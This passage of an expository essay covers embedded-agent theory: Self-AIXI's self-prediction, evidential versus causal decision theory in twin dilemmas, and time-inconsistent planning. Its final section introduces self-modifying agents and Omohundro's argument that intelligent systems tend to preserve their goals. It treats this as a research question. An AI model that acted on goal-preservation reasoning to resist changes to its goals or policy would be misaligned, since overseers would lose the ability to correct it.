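Self-AIXI compares only its immediate actions. The *k*-step planners of Meulemans and colleagues look further ahead before they rely on the self-model. Leaving out a scaling factor, the definition is

$$Q^{1}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[\,r+\gamma V_\rho(hae)\,\big]$$

$$Q^{k}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{k-1}(hae,a')\,\big]$$

where $V_\rho(hae)$ is the reward the agent expects if the self-model chooses all its actions from that point on. A planner with Self-AIXI's two mixtures could search in the same way.

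Suppose an agent is walking along a path with a prize of 10 points at the end. It can stop at any time and take 6 points instead, and points lose a little of their value with every step. At first, its self-model predicts that it will always stop at the next opportunity. If the agent plans two steps ahead, it walks on only when the prize is at most two steps away. From three steps away, the best outcome it can foresee from walking on is stopping later for 6 points, which is slightly worse than stopping now.

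The agent now practises from starting points all along the path, and its self-model learns that it walks the last two steps. When it next starts four steps from the prize, it plans two steps and the self-model predicts that it will walk the other two, so it walks on. Once the self-model has learned this too, the agent walks on from six steps away, then from eight, although it never searches more than two steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as *distilling* *k*-step planning into the self-model, which means training the self-model to predict what the planning produces. They say that this gives an effective 2*k*-step planner, "and so forth indefinitely", and prove that, under further assumptions about the agent's beliefs, the process leads to optimal planning with an unlimited horizon.

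DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses the same idea. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A tree search then examines possible continuations, concentrating on moves with a high probability and using the network's estimates to evaluate the positions it reaches. AlphaZero plays a move that the search favours. Training later adjusts the network so that its probabilities match how strongly the search favoured each move and its estimate matches the result of the game. Later searches can then start from moves that previously took a search to find. MuZero works similarly but also learns a model of how the game responds to each move, so it can plan without being given the rules.

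The network's move probabilities are a self-model in the sense used here because they predict what the program will choose after it has searched. In self-play they also predict the opponent's choices, since the opponent runs the same network. Catt and colleagues note that such programs were already successful when little theory explained why distillation should lead to good policies. With Self-AIXI, they try to provide that theory for an agent that relies as much as possible on distillation and as little as possible on search.

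They also ran a small experiment with an approximation of AIXI that estimates values by simulating 500 possible futures for each decision. In one version, the simulated agent acted at random once it went beyond the search tree built so far. In the other, a learned model of the agent's own behaviour predicted its actions. Each version played each of five simple games once, for 10,000 steps. The table shows the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

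| Game | Random later actions | Self-predicted later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker (a simplified poker) | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Self-prediction helped in the last three games and made no significant difference in the first two. With one run per game, this is weak evidence. The baseline was also weak, because an agent that simulates itself acting at random already has a self-model, though a very bad one. Earlier work showed that this agent can play these games optimally too, given more experience and computation.

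### The leap that the agent never takes

An agent can't safely rely on learning to correct a bad self-model, because the bad model may prevent that learning. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose the points are the same as for the robot at the fork: 10 for reaching the other island, 0 for drowning and 6 for staying put. The agent can leap (L) or remain (R).

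If the self-model assigns equal probability to swimming and sinking, a one-step planner values L at 5 and chooses R, as the robot did, whereas a two-step planner values L at 10 and leaps. The one-step planner would have swum too, because once in the water it would only have had to compare 10 with 0.

Suppose the agent faces this choice every day. It remains every day, and its self-model soon predicts this with near certainty, but it gets no evidence about what it would do in the water. Two hypotheses that differ only in whether the agent would swim or sink give the same probability to everything that actually happens, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio of their probabilities. If they start out equally probable, L stays at 5 forever. A prior that gave the swimming hypothesis more than 60% of their combined weight would get the agent into the water, but its success would then depend on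 the prior rather than on anything it had learned.

The same difficulty appears in the convergence proof for Self-AIXI. Catt and colleagues first show that if Self-AIXI's own policy is on its list, ζ comes to predict its actions correctly along the path it follows. Choosing the best immediate action then no longer improves on what ζ predicts, since the two agree. To get from there to optimal behaviour, they need a condition on the *shortfall* Δ(*h*), the gap between the best achievable value after history *h* and the value that the agent's policy would bring:

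$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\le(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The left side of the condition uses the next action that leads to the largest expected shortfall, and the right side uses the action the agent would actually take. With γ = 0.9, the shortfall after the first action can be at most about 11% larger than the shortfall after the second. The proof applies this condition to the values that ζ predicts. For a single crossing, the shortfall after remaining is 0, because there is nothing left to decide. The shortfall after leaping is 10 − 5 = 5, so the condition fails.

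Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets the condition "sensible off-policy", and they conjecture that Self-AIXI meets it except with some exotic lists of environments. If it does, and if its own policy is on its list of policies, then Self-AIXI's expected performance, calculated with ξ, converges to AIXI's in every listed environment. Its real performance converges too if ξ would also learn to predict what happens under AIXI's policy. Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI learns to be optimal throughout a class of environments if some sequence of policies can do so and the self-model's value keeps up with those policies, but they had found no interesting class for which all the assumptions hold.

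*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* identifies two gaps in this argument. The first is that Catt and colleagues give no example of a list that contains Self-AIXI's own policy. A designer can't simply add the policy, because a longer list changes ζ, which changes the values of actions and may change the policy. The paper closes this gap by using an idealised device called a reflective oracle to build a list that contains the agent. The second gap, which the paper leaves open, is that nobody had shown the off-policy condition, which it calls "reasonable off-policy", to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Wyeth is more critical, writing that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". This seems fair in the islands example, where the condition amounts to the agent knowing that it would swim although it has never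 been in the water.

The paper also finds an error in the value formula. The weights ω(π | *h*) describe the agent's beliefs about its policy before it takes action *a*, but by its next choice the agent will have updated on having taken *a*. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that its policy is to remain, but to swim if it ever finds itself in the water, and assigns the other 1% to a policy of leaping and then sinking. The printed formula gives L a value of 9.9, so the agent leaps. The correct weights account for the fact that leaping would prove to the agent that it was following the second policy. L is then worth 0, so the agent remains, as it was 99% sure it would.

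This example also shows that an agent can be highly confident in its own policy and still not act almost optimally. The agent gives its true policy a probability of 99%, and the result would be the same with 99.9999%. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent will act almost optimally if this probability is high enough, but has since marked the theorem as broken. He doubts that it is true as stated, because an agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. An agent's choices are optimal if it has exactly correct beliefs about what it would do in every situation, including those it never reaches.

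### Exploring, and what it costs

Kim and Lee remove the off-policy condition by making Self-AIXI explore. With a small probability τ, it ignores its values and picks an action at random. Suppose that τ is 10% and that a lifeguard always rescues the agent, so that it loses only the day's points if it sinks. The agent now leaps on about one day in twenty, and once in the water it swims 95% of the time. After its self-model has learned this, L is worth 9.5 and the agent starts to leap whenever it isn't exploring. It then averages about 9.3 points a day, not 10, because it continues to make random choices.

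Kim and Lee prove that, in general, Self-AIXI with exploration eventually comes within a margin of optimal performance, and that the margin depends on τ. They still assume that the agent's own policy is on its list. The proof relies on every sequence of actions now having some chance of occurring, so the self-model can't stay wrong about any of them for ever. But that chance can be tiny. With two actions to choose from and τ at 10%, the probability of a particular sequence of ten actions could be as low as one in ten trillion. Reaching the margin can therefore take a very long time, unless what the self-model learns in one situation carries over to others.

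Exploration is also dangerous where mistakes are permanent. Without the lifeguard, an agent that leaps on 95% of days and sinks on 5% of its swims survives for about three weeks on average. The agent still counts as a success under the theorem, which compares it with the best policy available from its current situation, because no policy can help an agent that has already drowned. Catt and colleagues deliberately aimed for a weaker kind of optimality, citing earlier work showing that agents which meet the strictest standards also "die with certainty".

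An agent that plans its whole future would leap without this trouble, since it assumes that it will do the best thing in the water. That assumption fails in Wyeth's other main example, where a robot is cleaning up the site of a nuclear disaster and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory, making it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own behaviour can learn from its record that it behaves badly there. Wyeth concludes that there is probably an inherent trade-off between trusting one's later choices and being able to discover that they will go wrong. A *k*-step planner balances the two according to the value of *k*. With *k* = 2 it leaps into the water, but it also walks into any room where the radiation would spoil only its next action.

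## Whether an agent's own choice is evidence about the world

Meulemans and colleagues describe a kind of embedded agent that has beliefs about whole universes, including itself. Such an agent therefore has to update on its own action as it would on any other fact.

### What the update does

Let λ be a possible universe, $w(\lambda\mid h)$ its probability after history *h*, and ρ the average of all the universes' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. To consider an action *a*, the agent first applies Bayes' rule to the action and then predicts the next observation *e*:

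$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad \rho(e\mid ha)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid ha)\,\lambda(e\mid ha)$$

A decoupled agent skips the first step, so the action it is considering doesn't change the weights of its hypotheses.

Suppose the agent and another player must each cooperate or defect, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be in either of two universes. In the first, each player cooperates 90% of the time, and in the second, each cooperates 10% of the time. Within each universe, the players choose independently. Before it considers its own choice, the agent gives the other player a 50% chance of cooperating. If it supposes that it will cooperate, its probability of being in the first universe rises to 90%, and the other player's chance of cooperating becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it supposes that it will defect, that chance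 becomes 0.18. Neither player influences the other. Their choices are correlated only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in, and if it knew, its own choice would not be further evidence about the other player's.

Meulemans and colleagues call beliefs like these *coupled*, and measure the coupling in a universe made up of policy π and environment ν by

$$S=\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

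In the example, each universe has probability 0.5, and so do its policy and its environment, which gives log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. If *S* is zero for every universe, an embedded agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one. A joint model therefore changes behaviour only if the agent's starting beliefs connect the kind of agent it is with the kind of world it is in.

The term $\rho(a\mid h)$ is an act credence, and it can't be zero because the update divides by it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) imposes the same requirement, because an agent can't condition on an action that it is certain it won't take. This resembles Levi's weak thesis that a deliberating agent must treat all its options as serious possibilities.

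### Evidential and causal value

The two decision theories that disagreed in Damascus also disagree about this update. Let *s* be a hidden state of the world that the action doesn't affect, such as where Death is waiting. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the two theories predict the result *e* of action *a* by

$$\text{evidential:}\quad P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

$$\text{causal:}\quad P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

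The expression do(*a*) means that the agent treats its action as if something outside the world had set it, and ignores whatever in the world led to it. The formulas differ only in the last term, because the evidential agent uses the action to revise its belief about the hidden state and the causal agent does not.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. The hidden state is the content of the closed box. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in it if he expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if he expected the agent to take both. An evidential agent takes only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. A causal agent takes both, because the contents are already fixed and the open box adds a thousand either way. Taking one box has the higher evidential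 value even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, provided his probability of being right is the same for either choice and above 0.5005. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect problems with this structure to be fairly common, for example when an employer predicts whether an employee is trustworthy, or when someone can read an AI system's source code.

An agent that acts repeatedly can treat only its next action as evidence about the next observation, or it can treat the rest of its plan as evidence too. Everitt and colleagues define both versions, which are the same when there is only one decision. Meulemans and colleagues use the first. They choose evidential over causal decision theory because it makes more cooperation possible, and because today's predictive models in machine learning estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. These are good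 reasons to study such agents, but they don't show that the agents choose rationally.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The standard test case is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. The table shows the agent's own payoff.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability *p*, whichever choice that is. Then the evidential values are

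$$V(\text{cooperate})=3p,\qquad V(\text{defect})=5(1-p)+p=5-4p$$

and cooperating is better when 7*p* > 5, so when *p* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. With an exact copy that always matches, the agent compares 3 with 1. The two universes described above give *p* = 0.82, so cooperating is worth 2.46 and defecting 1.72.

A causal agent uses the same probability *c* that the twin cooperates when evaluating either action. Cooperating is worth 3*c* and defecting is worth 5*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + 4*c*, so defecting is better by 1 + *c*, whatever *c* is. Learning that the twin is an exact copy doesn't change this, because the agent learns only that *c* will turn out to be 0 or 1.

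### Why simple hypotheses favour similar agents

Whether an embedded agent cooperates depends on how strongly its starting beliefs are coupled. Meulemans and colleagues argue that some coupling is reasonable because agents often have something in common. Agents may share an origin, as when several AI systems run on the same base model or organisms share genes, or they may have separately reached the same solution to a problem. An agent unsure about the common factor can learn about it from its own behaviour.

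Meulemans and colleagues also argue from simplicity. An agent like AIXI assigns a universe that takes ℓ bits to describe a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$. Describing a universe with two identical agents takes one agent program and an instruction to use it twice, so the description is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two unrelated agents of the same complexity. They prove that a prior of this kind is always coupled, whichever programming language is used to measure description length, and that for some pairs of policy and environment the coupling is arbitrarily large.

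The theorem doesn't establish that the coupling is strong enough in any particular game. If an agent program takes 1,000 bits, a universe with a copy outweighs a universe with one *particular* unrelated opponent by a factor of around $2^{1000}$. But there are a vast number of possible unrelated opponents, and their combined weight can be comparable to that of the copy. So the preference for simplicity gives the copy hypothesis a non-negligible prior probability, but the agent still needs evidence to become confident in it.

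An example in the paper shows how evidence can do so. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each cares only about the current round, so neither has any reason to reward or punish the other. They don't know that they are identical. Each gives probability α to the hypothesis that its opponent is a copy, and otherwise assumes that the opponent's policy is an independent draw from a long list. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once the copy hypothesis is more likely than not. After *k* rounds in which both defected, this happens when

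$$\alpha>\frac{m_k}{1+m_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the probability that a policy drawn from the list would have defected in all *k* rounds. Say that α is 10% and that $m_k$ halves with each of the first few rounds. After three rounds the threshold is 11%, and after four it is 6%. The agents therefore defect four times, and their matching defections persuade each of them that the other is a copy. From the fifth round on they cooperate for good. If α is too small compared with the weight of policies that always defect, they never start. The same agents in the same game can therefore settle on either outcome, depending on a number that they started with.

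### Embedded equilibria

Classical game theory describes stable play as a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once is never a Nash equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium either, because in that kind of equilibrium a player who ignores its signal still expects the others to follow theirs. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define two new kinds of equilibrium.

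In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own joint model when its own choice is treated as evidence, and the model's predictions match what happens. Mutual cooperation qualifies if each twin believes that the other cooperates exactly when it does. But if both always cooperate and both know it, each gives defection a probability of 0, so the probability that the twin would cooperate *given* that the agent defects is undefined. The definition therefore uses a limit in which both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, as ε shrinks to zero. For every positive ε, a defecting agent is certain that its twin defects too, so this belief also holds in the limit.

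The limit could instead be taken over beliefs that assign probability 1 − ε to both cooperating and ε to the agent defecting against a cooperating twin. As ε goes to zero, these beliefs also converge to certain mutual cooperation, but the agent now expects a payoff of 5 if it defects, so cooperation is no longer its best choice. In the limit, the two sets of beliefs differ only about what would happen if the agent defected, which it never does.

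An *embedded equilibrium* removes this freedom. All the agents know one another's policies and share a distribution over allowed universes, which reflects real constraints such as genetic kinship or a training set-up in which an agent plays against itself. When an agent considers an action it would never take, it uses this distribution to work out what the others would do. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a suitable distribution, and every embedded equilibrium is a subjective equilibrium, but neither statement holds in reverse.

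In repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, the agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some weight to the universe the agents are actually in. If the agents also share the same joint model, their play comes close to that of an embedded equilibrium. Outside such games, subjective embedded equilibrium rules out very little. When agents must learn their rewards and can't see everything, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent may be convinced that departing from its routine would show that it lives in a terrible universe. Like the swimmer who never leaps, it never finds out whether this is true, because it never departs.

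In this wider setting, a decoupled agent can also cooperate if it falsely believes that its environment contains a mechanism that copies its move. It then cooperates for causal reasons, but it can behave the same way as an embedded agent that treats its choice as evidence. Observing that an agent cooperates with its copy therefore doesn't show which decision theory it follows.

### When the joint model doesn't learn

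Treating its own actions as part of the data can also make it harder for an agent to learn about the environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies *joint AIXI*, the most direct embedded version of AIXI. Joint AIXI considers every program that could produce the whole history of actions and observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and plans with the resulting predictions.

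Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on a very easy environment in which each observation is a copy of the last action, 0 or 1. Ordinary AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes, because the copying rule is one of its hypotheses and always predicts correctly. Its probability for the true observations therefore never falls below that rule's starting weight. In joint AIXI, each hypothesis must also predict the actions, so one that contains the copying rule still loses weight when it predicts the actions badly. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint model's probability for the true observations shrinks to zero. Its confidence that the next observation will be a copy never settles at 1.

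In the proof, an adversary chooses the sequence, which no program can generate. Wyeth and Hutter allow this because joint AIXI's own choices are also uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include a correct description of how it acts. But joint AIXI may never choose the actions in the proof, and they leave open whether it behaves well in reasonable environments.

*Normalising* the joint model's probabilities for the next observation, which means dividing each by their sum, removes the failure. The probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs the model considers stop producing output. If the model gives 0.6 to the correct observation and 0.001 to the wrong one, the normalised probability of the correct one is 0.998. With this correction, the joint model learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. So in the copying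 example, almost all the missing probability went to the history breaking off rather than to the wrong observation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with an element of chance, but the question is open.

They also describe a compromise that keeps the joint hypotheses but scores each one only on how well it predicts observations. This mixture does at least as well as AIXI's mixture, up to a constant factor, so it learns the copying rule without normalisation. However, the agent's actions no longer count as evidence about which hypothesis is true, and using them as evidence was the reason for having coupled beliefs.

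### The causal theorist's reply

A causal theorist can accept the whole calculation with *p* and still defect. Defecting gives the agent a higher score whatever the twin does: 5 instead of 3 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. The agent's choice can't change what the twin does, so the agent has no reason to let that choice change its estimate of the twin's action. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential theory recommends managing the news, which means choosing the action one would be happiest to hear about rather than the one that does the most good. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with this complaint but think Lewis's example, Newcomb's problem, doesn't prove it, because other theories also recommend taking one box.

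A medical case supports the complaint better. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes people unwell and also attracts them to cats. Someone offers the agent a kitten to stroke. Stroking it is pleasant and can't cause an infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. If stroking is worth 1, infection is worth −10, and the probability of infection is 20% for those who stroke and 5% for those who don't, then the evidential value of stroking is 1 − 2 = −1, against −0.5 for refusing. The evidential agent therefore refuses a harmless pleasure. It can avoid this if the parasite affects its choice only through a liking for cats that it can notice in itself. Once it has noticed the liking, it learns nothing more from its choice about whether it is infected. An agent that can't observe its own inclinations well can't use this defence.

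Meulemans and colleagues reply that the causal calculation suits agents that are outside their worlds. An embedded agent's decision is an event inside the universe, they argue, so treating it as an outside intervention discards information and makes predictions worse. They prove that coupled beliefs predict at least as well on average as the decoupled version of the same beliefs. But the average uses the agent's own prior, so the result gives no independent reason to trust that prior. According to Everitt and colleagues, all embedded agents, including causal ones, treat their *past* actions as evidence, but only evidential agents do the same with an action they are still considering. A causal agent can therefore defect and then correctly conclude that its twin has probably defected too.

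Experiments can measure how often two similar agents match, and so whether *p* is above 5/7 in a given case, but the two sides can agree on *p* and still disagree about what to do, so better prediction won't settle the dispute. Comparing scores won't settle it either. Evidential twins get 3 each and causal twins get 1 each, but the causal theorist answers that each evidential twin would have got 5 by defecting, and that they did well only because their opponents cooperated.

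They disagree about what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise. Suppose that both twins run the same deterministic program, and that it cooperates. If we imagine the agent defecting because its output is tampered with after the program runs, the twin still cooperates and the agent gets 5. If we imagine instead that the program itself gives a different answer, both twins defect and the agent gets 1. Even a causal theorist would cooperate if the intervention were on the shared program. Under *functional decision theory*, an agent always reasons this way, choosing the best output for its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. But as Meulemans and colleagues point out, the theory has no agreed mathematics for what would follow if a deterministic program gave an output that it doesn't give. Their own agents avoid the question as long as they are unsure which program they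 are running. Once an agent is certain that it will cooperate, it again needs a limit or a shared distribution to define what its defection would mean, and it can't learn from its observations which one is correct.

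## Planning around one's own later choices

A planner can forecast its later choices, but how it should use the forecasts is less obvious. People often abandon their plans, yet someone who plans to start a task tomorrow normally assumes they will, without considering how likely that is. A planner that ignores the chance of abandoning its plan can end up worse off.

### A plan that the planner won't carry out

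The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that the preferences of people and other animals can reverse as time passes because they give extra weight to rewards that are close at hand. Someone may prefer a large later reward to a small earlier one, but switch once the small one is within reach.

Suppose that a planner counts everything that happens after today at half its value. A task costs 6 in effort tomorrow and pays 10 the day after. To do it, the planner must register today, which costs 1. Today, registering and then doing the task is worth

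$$-1+\tfrac12(-6+10)=1$$

so the plan looks worthwhile. Tomorrow the effort will be immediate and only the pay will count half. Doing the task will then be worth −6 + 5 = −1, and the planner will prefer to skip it.

A *naive* planner assumes that it will follow whichever plan looks best today. It registers, then skips the task and loses the fee of 1. A *sophisticated* planner predicts what it will want tomorrow, sees that it would waste the fee, and doesn't register. The distinction goes back to work by the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s. In the terms used earlier for the robot at the fork, the naive planner takes a maximum over its later actions, scored by today's preferences, and the sophisticated planner uses an accurate self-model. If the self-model gives a probability *q* to doing the task, registering is worth 2*q* − 1, so the planner should register only if *q* is above one half.

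The two planners would agree if they discounted by a constant factor γ per day. The task would be worth γ(10γ − 6) today and 10γ − 6 tomorrow, and these always have the same sign.

A sophisticated planner avoids the loss but also gives up the gain of 1 it could have had by doing the task. One remedy is to change tomorrow's incentives. If the planner promises today to pay a friend 2 if it skips the task, tomorrow it will compare −1 for doing the task with −2 for skipping it, and do the task. Retirement schemes that penalise early withdrawals work this way. Odysseus went further and had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't act on what he would want when he heard the Sirens. A naive planner sees no need for such arrangements and won't pay for them.

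### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational planner can often do without these devices. A *resolute* planner adopts a good plan and carries it out, even if it would prefer something else when the time comes. In the example, it registers and then does the task because it had planned to.

| Planner | Today | Tomorrow | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | registers | skips the task | −1 |
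| Sophisticated | doesn't register | has no task to do | 0 |
| Resolute | registers | does the task | 3 |

McClennen and David Gauthier defend resolute choice by evaluating ways of deliberating instead of single actions. They apply this to a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you get the money before the time for drinking it, whether or not you drink it. By the afternoon, you will therefore have no reason to drink it. If you foresee this at midnight, it is hard to form the intention. A resolute planner can form the intention and collect the money, but McClennen and Gauthier accept that the planner must then drink the toxin, a conclusion many people find absurd.

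In Michael Bratman's version, a planner should generally keep to a plan if it would later regret dropping it. This supports doing the task, since a planner that skips it will wish it hadn't when payday comes. But it doesn't obviously support drinking the toxin, because someone who has the million and has stayed well has little to regret. In more recent work, Bratman suggests that a rational planner may be under pressure to change its preference so that it doesn't have to act against what it prefers.

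Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resolve matters so much. Someone who surfs the web when they should be writing a memo can always surf for one more second and still finish the memo, but they can't do so indefinitely. They need to stop early enough to finish, but not at a moment they had planned. This reply works for projects made up of many small steps, none of them essential, but the task in the example depends on one decision.

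A naive planner and a resolute one make the same calculation today and both register, differing only in what they do tomorrow. So a planner deciding whether to rely on its resolve has to predict whether it will follow through. If it is resolute, an accurate self-model will predict that it does the task, and the sophisticated calculation will also favour registering. Resolute choice is therefore best understood as a view about which policy a planner should have, and a resolute planner still needs to predict its own behaviour.

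### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers discuss the same problem through a case that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, accepting and not writing it is worth −10, and declining is worth 0, because someone else will then write an adequate review. He could write it if he accepted, but he tends to put things off. If there is a 20% chance that he would write it, the expected value of accepting is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, so declining is better.

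The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version to Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) in 1978. According to *actualism*, what the professor ought to do depends on what he would do after accepting, so he ought to decline. According to *possibilism*, he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. The two sides can agree about what he is able to do but disagree about whether his predictable failure affects his obligations. The debate usually assumes a definite fact about what he would do, whereas *Probabilism* proposes a solution that leaves his future free choices open.

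Possibilists object that actualism excuses people too easily, since the professor would escape a duty to help merely because he is disposed to neglect it. In their most troubling case, a murderer could refrain from killing anyone but will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism seems to imply that he ought to kill one today. Possibilism also preserves an attractive rule of logic, that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them.

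Actualists answer that the professor would bring about the worst result by doing what possibilism requires of him now. Christopher Woodard gives a similar case about money, in which a nervous flyer would be best off buying a plane ticket and using it, but won't board if she buys one. The claim that she should buy the ticket anyway looks plainly wrong. A friend who knew the professor well would also tell him to decline. Possibilists reply that the best advice isn't always true. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what he is told, and lives depend on his turning right, one should tell him to turn left.

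They also distinguish two kinds of obligation. The professor ought, without qualification, to accept and write, but given that he won't write, he ought to decline. This explains why both verdicts seem plausible. But if he has to answer the editor today and can see that he won't write, the actualist's recommendation to decline still stands.

Possibilism can be lenient about bad character too. Apathetic Andy could give his spare money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading moral philosophy, and the two courses would be equally good. In fact he will give only if he reads. Possibilism permits him to play, because he *could* still give tomorrow, while actualism requires him to read.

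Jackson and Pargetter hold that the professor ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they argue that he can do everything he ought. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that reason wouldn't hold, and he would have had no obligation to decline. However, they have to give up the rule of logic that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them, since on their view he ought to accept and write but it isn't the case that he ought to accept.

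On a third position, *securitism*, what an agent ought to do depends on what it can make sure of by what it intends now. Suppose the professor is about to accept with no intention of writing, but would write if he firmly resolved to today. Securitists such as Douglas Portmore say he ought to accept and form the resolution. If no resolution he could make today would last until the deadline, he ought to decline. Critics object that a bad enough character still cancels obligations on this view. As a rule for planning, though, securitism seems the best of the three. A planner following it treats a later choice as settled if its present plan can settle it, and otherwise predicts the choice. Its self-model therefore has to predict what it would do under each plan it might adopt, rather than give a single forecast of its usual behaviour.

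### Prediction as an excuse

Some philosophers find something evasive in predicting one's own free actions at all. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler return to the marathon runner, who this time has an 80% chance of running if given a place. They object that planning by expected value treats this chance like the odds in a lottery and leaves the runner with an incoherent view of the future: "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't."

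Like Vavova, they let evidence of difficulty shape the plan, but they don't treat it as a forecast of whether the runner will follow through. The plan can depend on having a healthy ankle, but not on still wanting to run, because an injury is a reason to stay at home and mere reluctance is not. They accept that the runner may not *know* that they will run, because there is a 20% chance of failure.

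This fits Professor Procrastinate less well than it fits a runner who risks only their own effort. If the professor decides to write the review and then doesn't, the book's author suffers. To answer the editor responsibly, he needs some idea of how likely he is to write it, and being determined doesn't give him one.

White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* defends predicting your own choices with an everyday example. You would like to phone your mother on Mother's Day, but your calls usually end with you saying something cruel. If you predict that this will happen again, you accept that a decision to be kind may not last, so it can be right to send an email instead. You can predict this and still accept that you would choose your words and be responsible for them. Predicting that you will probably fail to do the better thing also doesn't cancel your reasons for doing it. A criminal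 outside a police station may know that if he goes in, he will probably lose his nerve and walk out without confessing, but confessing could still matter so much that he should go in.

But White agrees that some uses of prediction are only excuses. Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, reasons that he will betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he may as well do it now, while it will get a laugh. The laugh was already a reason to tell, but his duty to his friend outweighed it, and expecting to fail shouldn't change that. White therefore proposes that someone who chooses a second-best option because they would fail at the best one may count only reasons that don't also favour the second-best option over the best. Sparing your mother's feelings counts, because a kind phone call would spare them too, but getting a laugh doesn't, because Pierre can get it only by giving up the best option,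 which is keeping the secret.

The rule gives an awkward result for the planner deciding whether to register. Saving the fee is a reason not to register even for a planner that would go on to do the task, so on a strict reading the planner cannot count it. It would then have to pay for a task it knows it will skip. The reason could instead be described as avoiding a *wasted* fee. The rule allows that reason, because the fee is wasted only if the planner skips the task. The result therefore depends on how the reason is described, and the rule looks more convincing for promises and loyalties than for ordinary costs.

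### Agents that can rewrite themselves

A planner that can change its own program can also deal with its later choices by deciding today what kind of agent will make them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's later versions also pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when this holds.

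In their model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. As with Hibbard's agent, utilities lie between 0 and 1. Since a policy's outputs include policies, no naming scheme can cover every policy, so the agent can choose only policies that have names, such as computer programs.

Let *u* and π be the agent's present utility function and policy, and let *u′* and π′ be the ones that action *a* would install. There are three ways to value the action:

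$$\text{hedonistic:}\quad Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u'(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\,\big]$$

$$\text{ignorant:}\quad Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\,\big]$$

$$\text{realistic:}\quad Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[\,u(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi'}(hae)\,\big]$$

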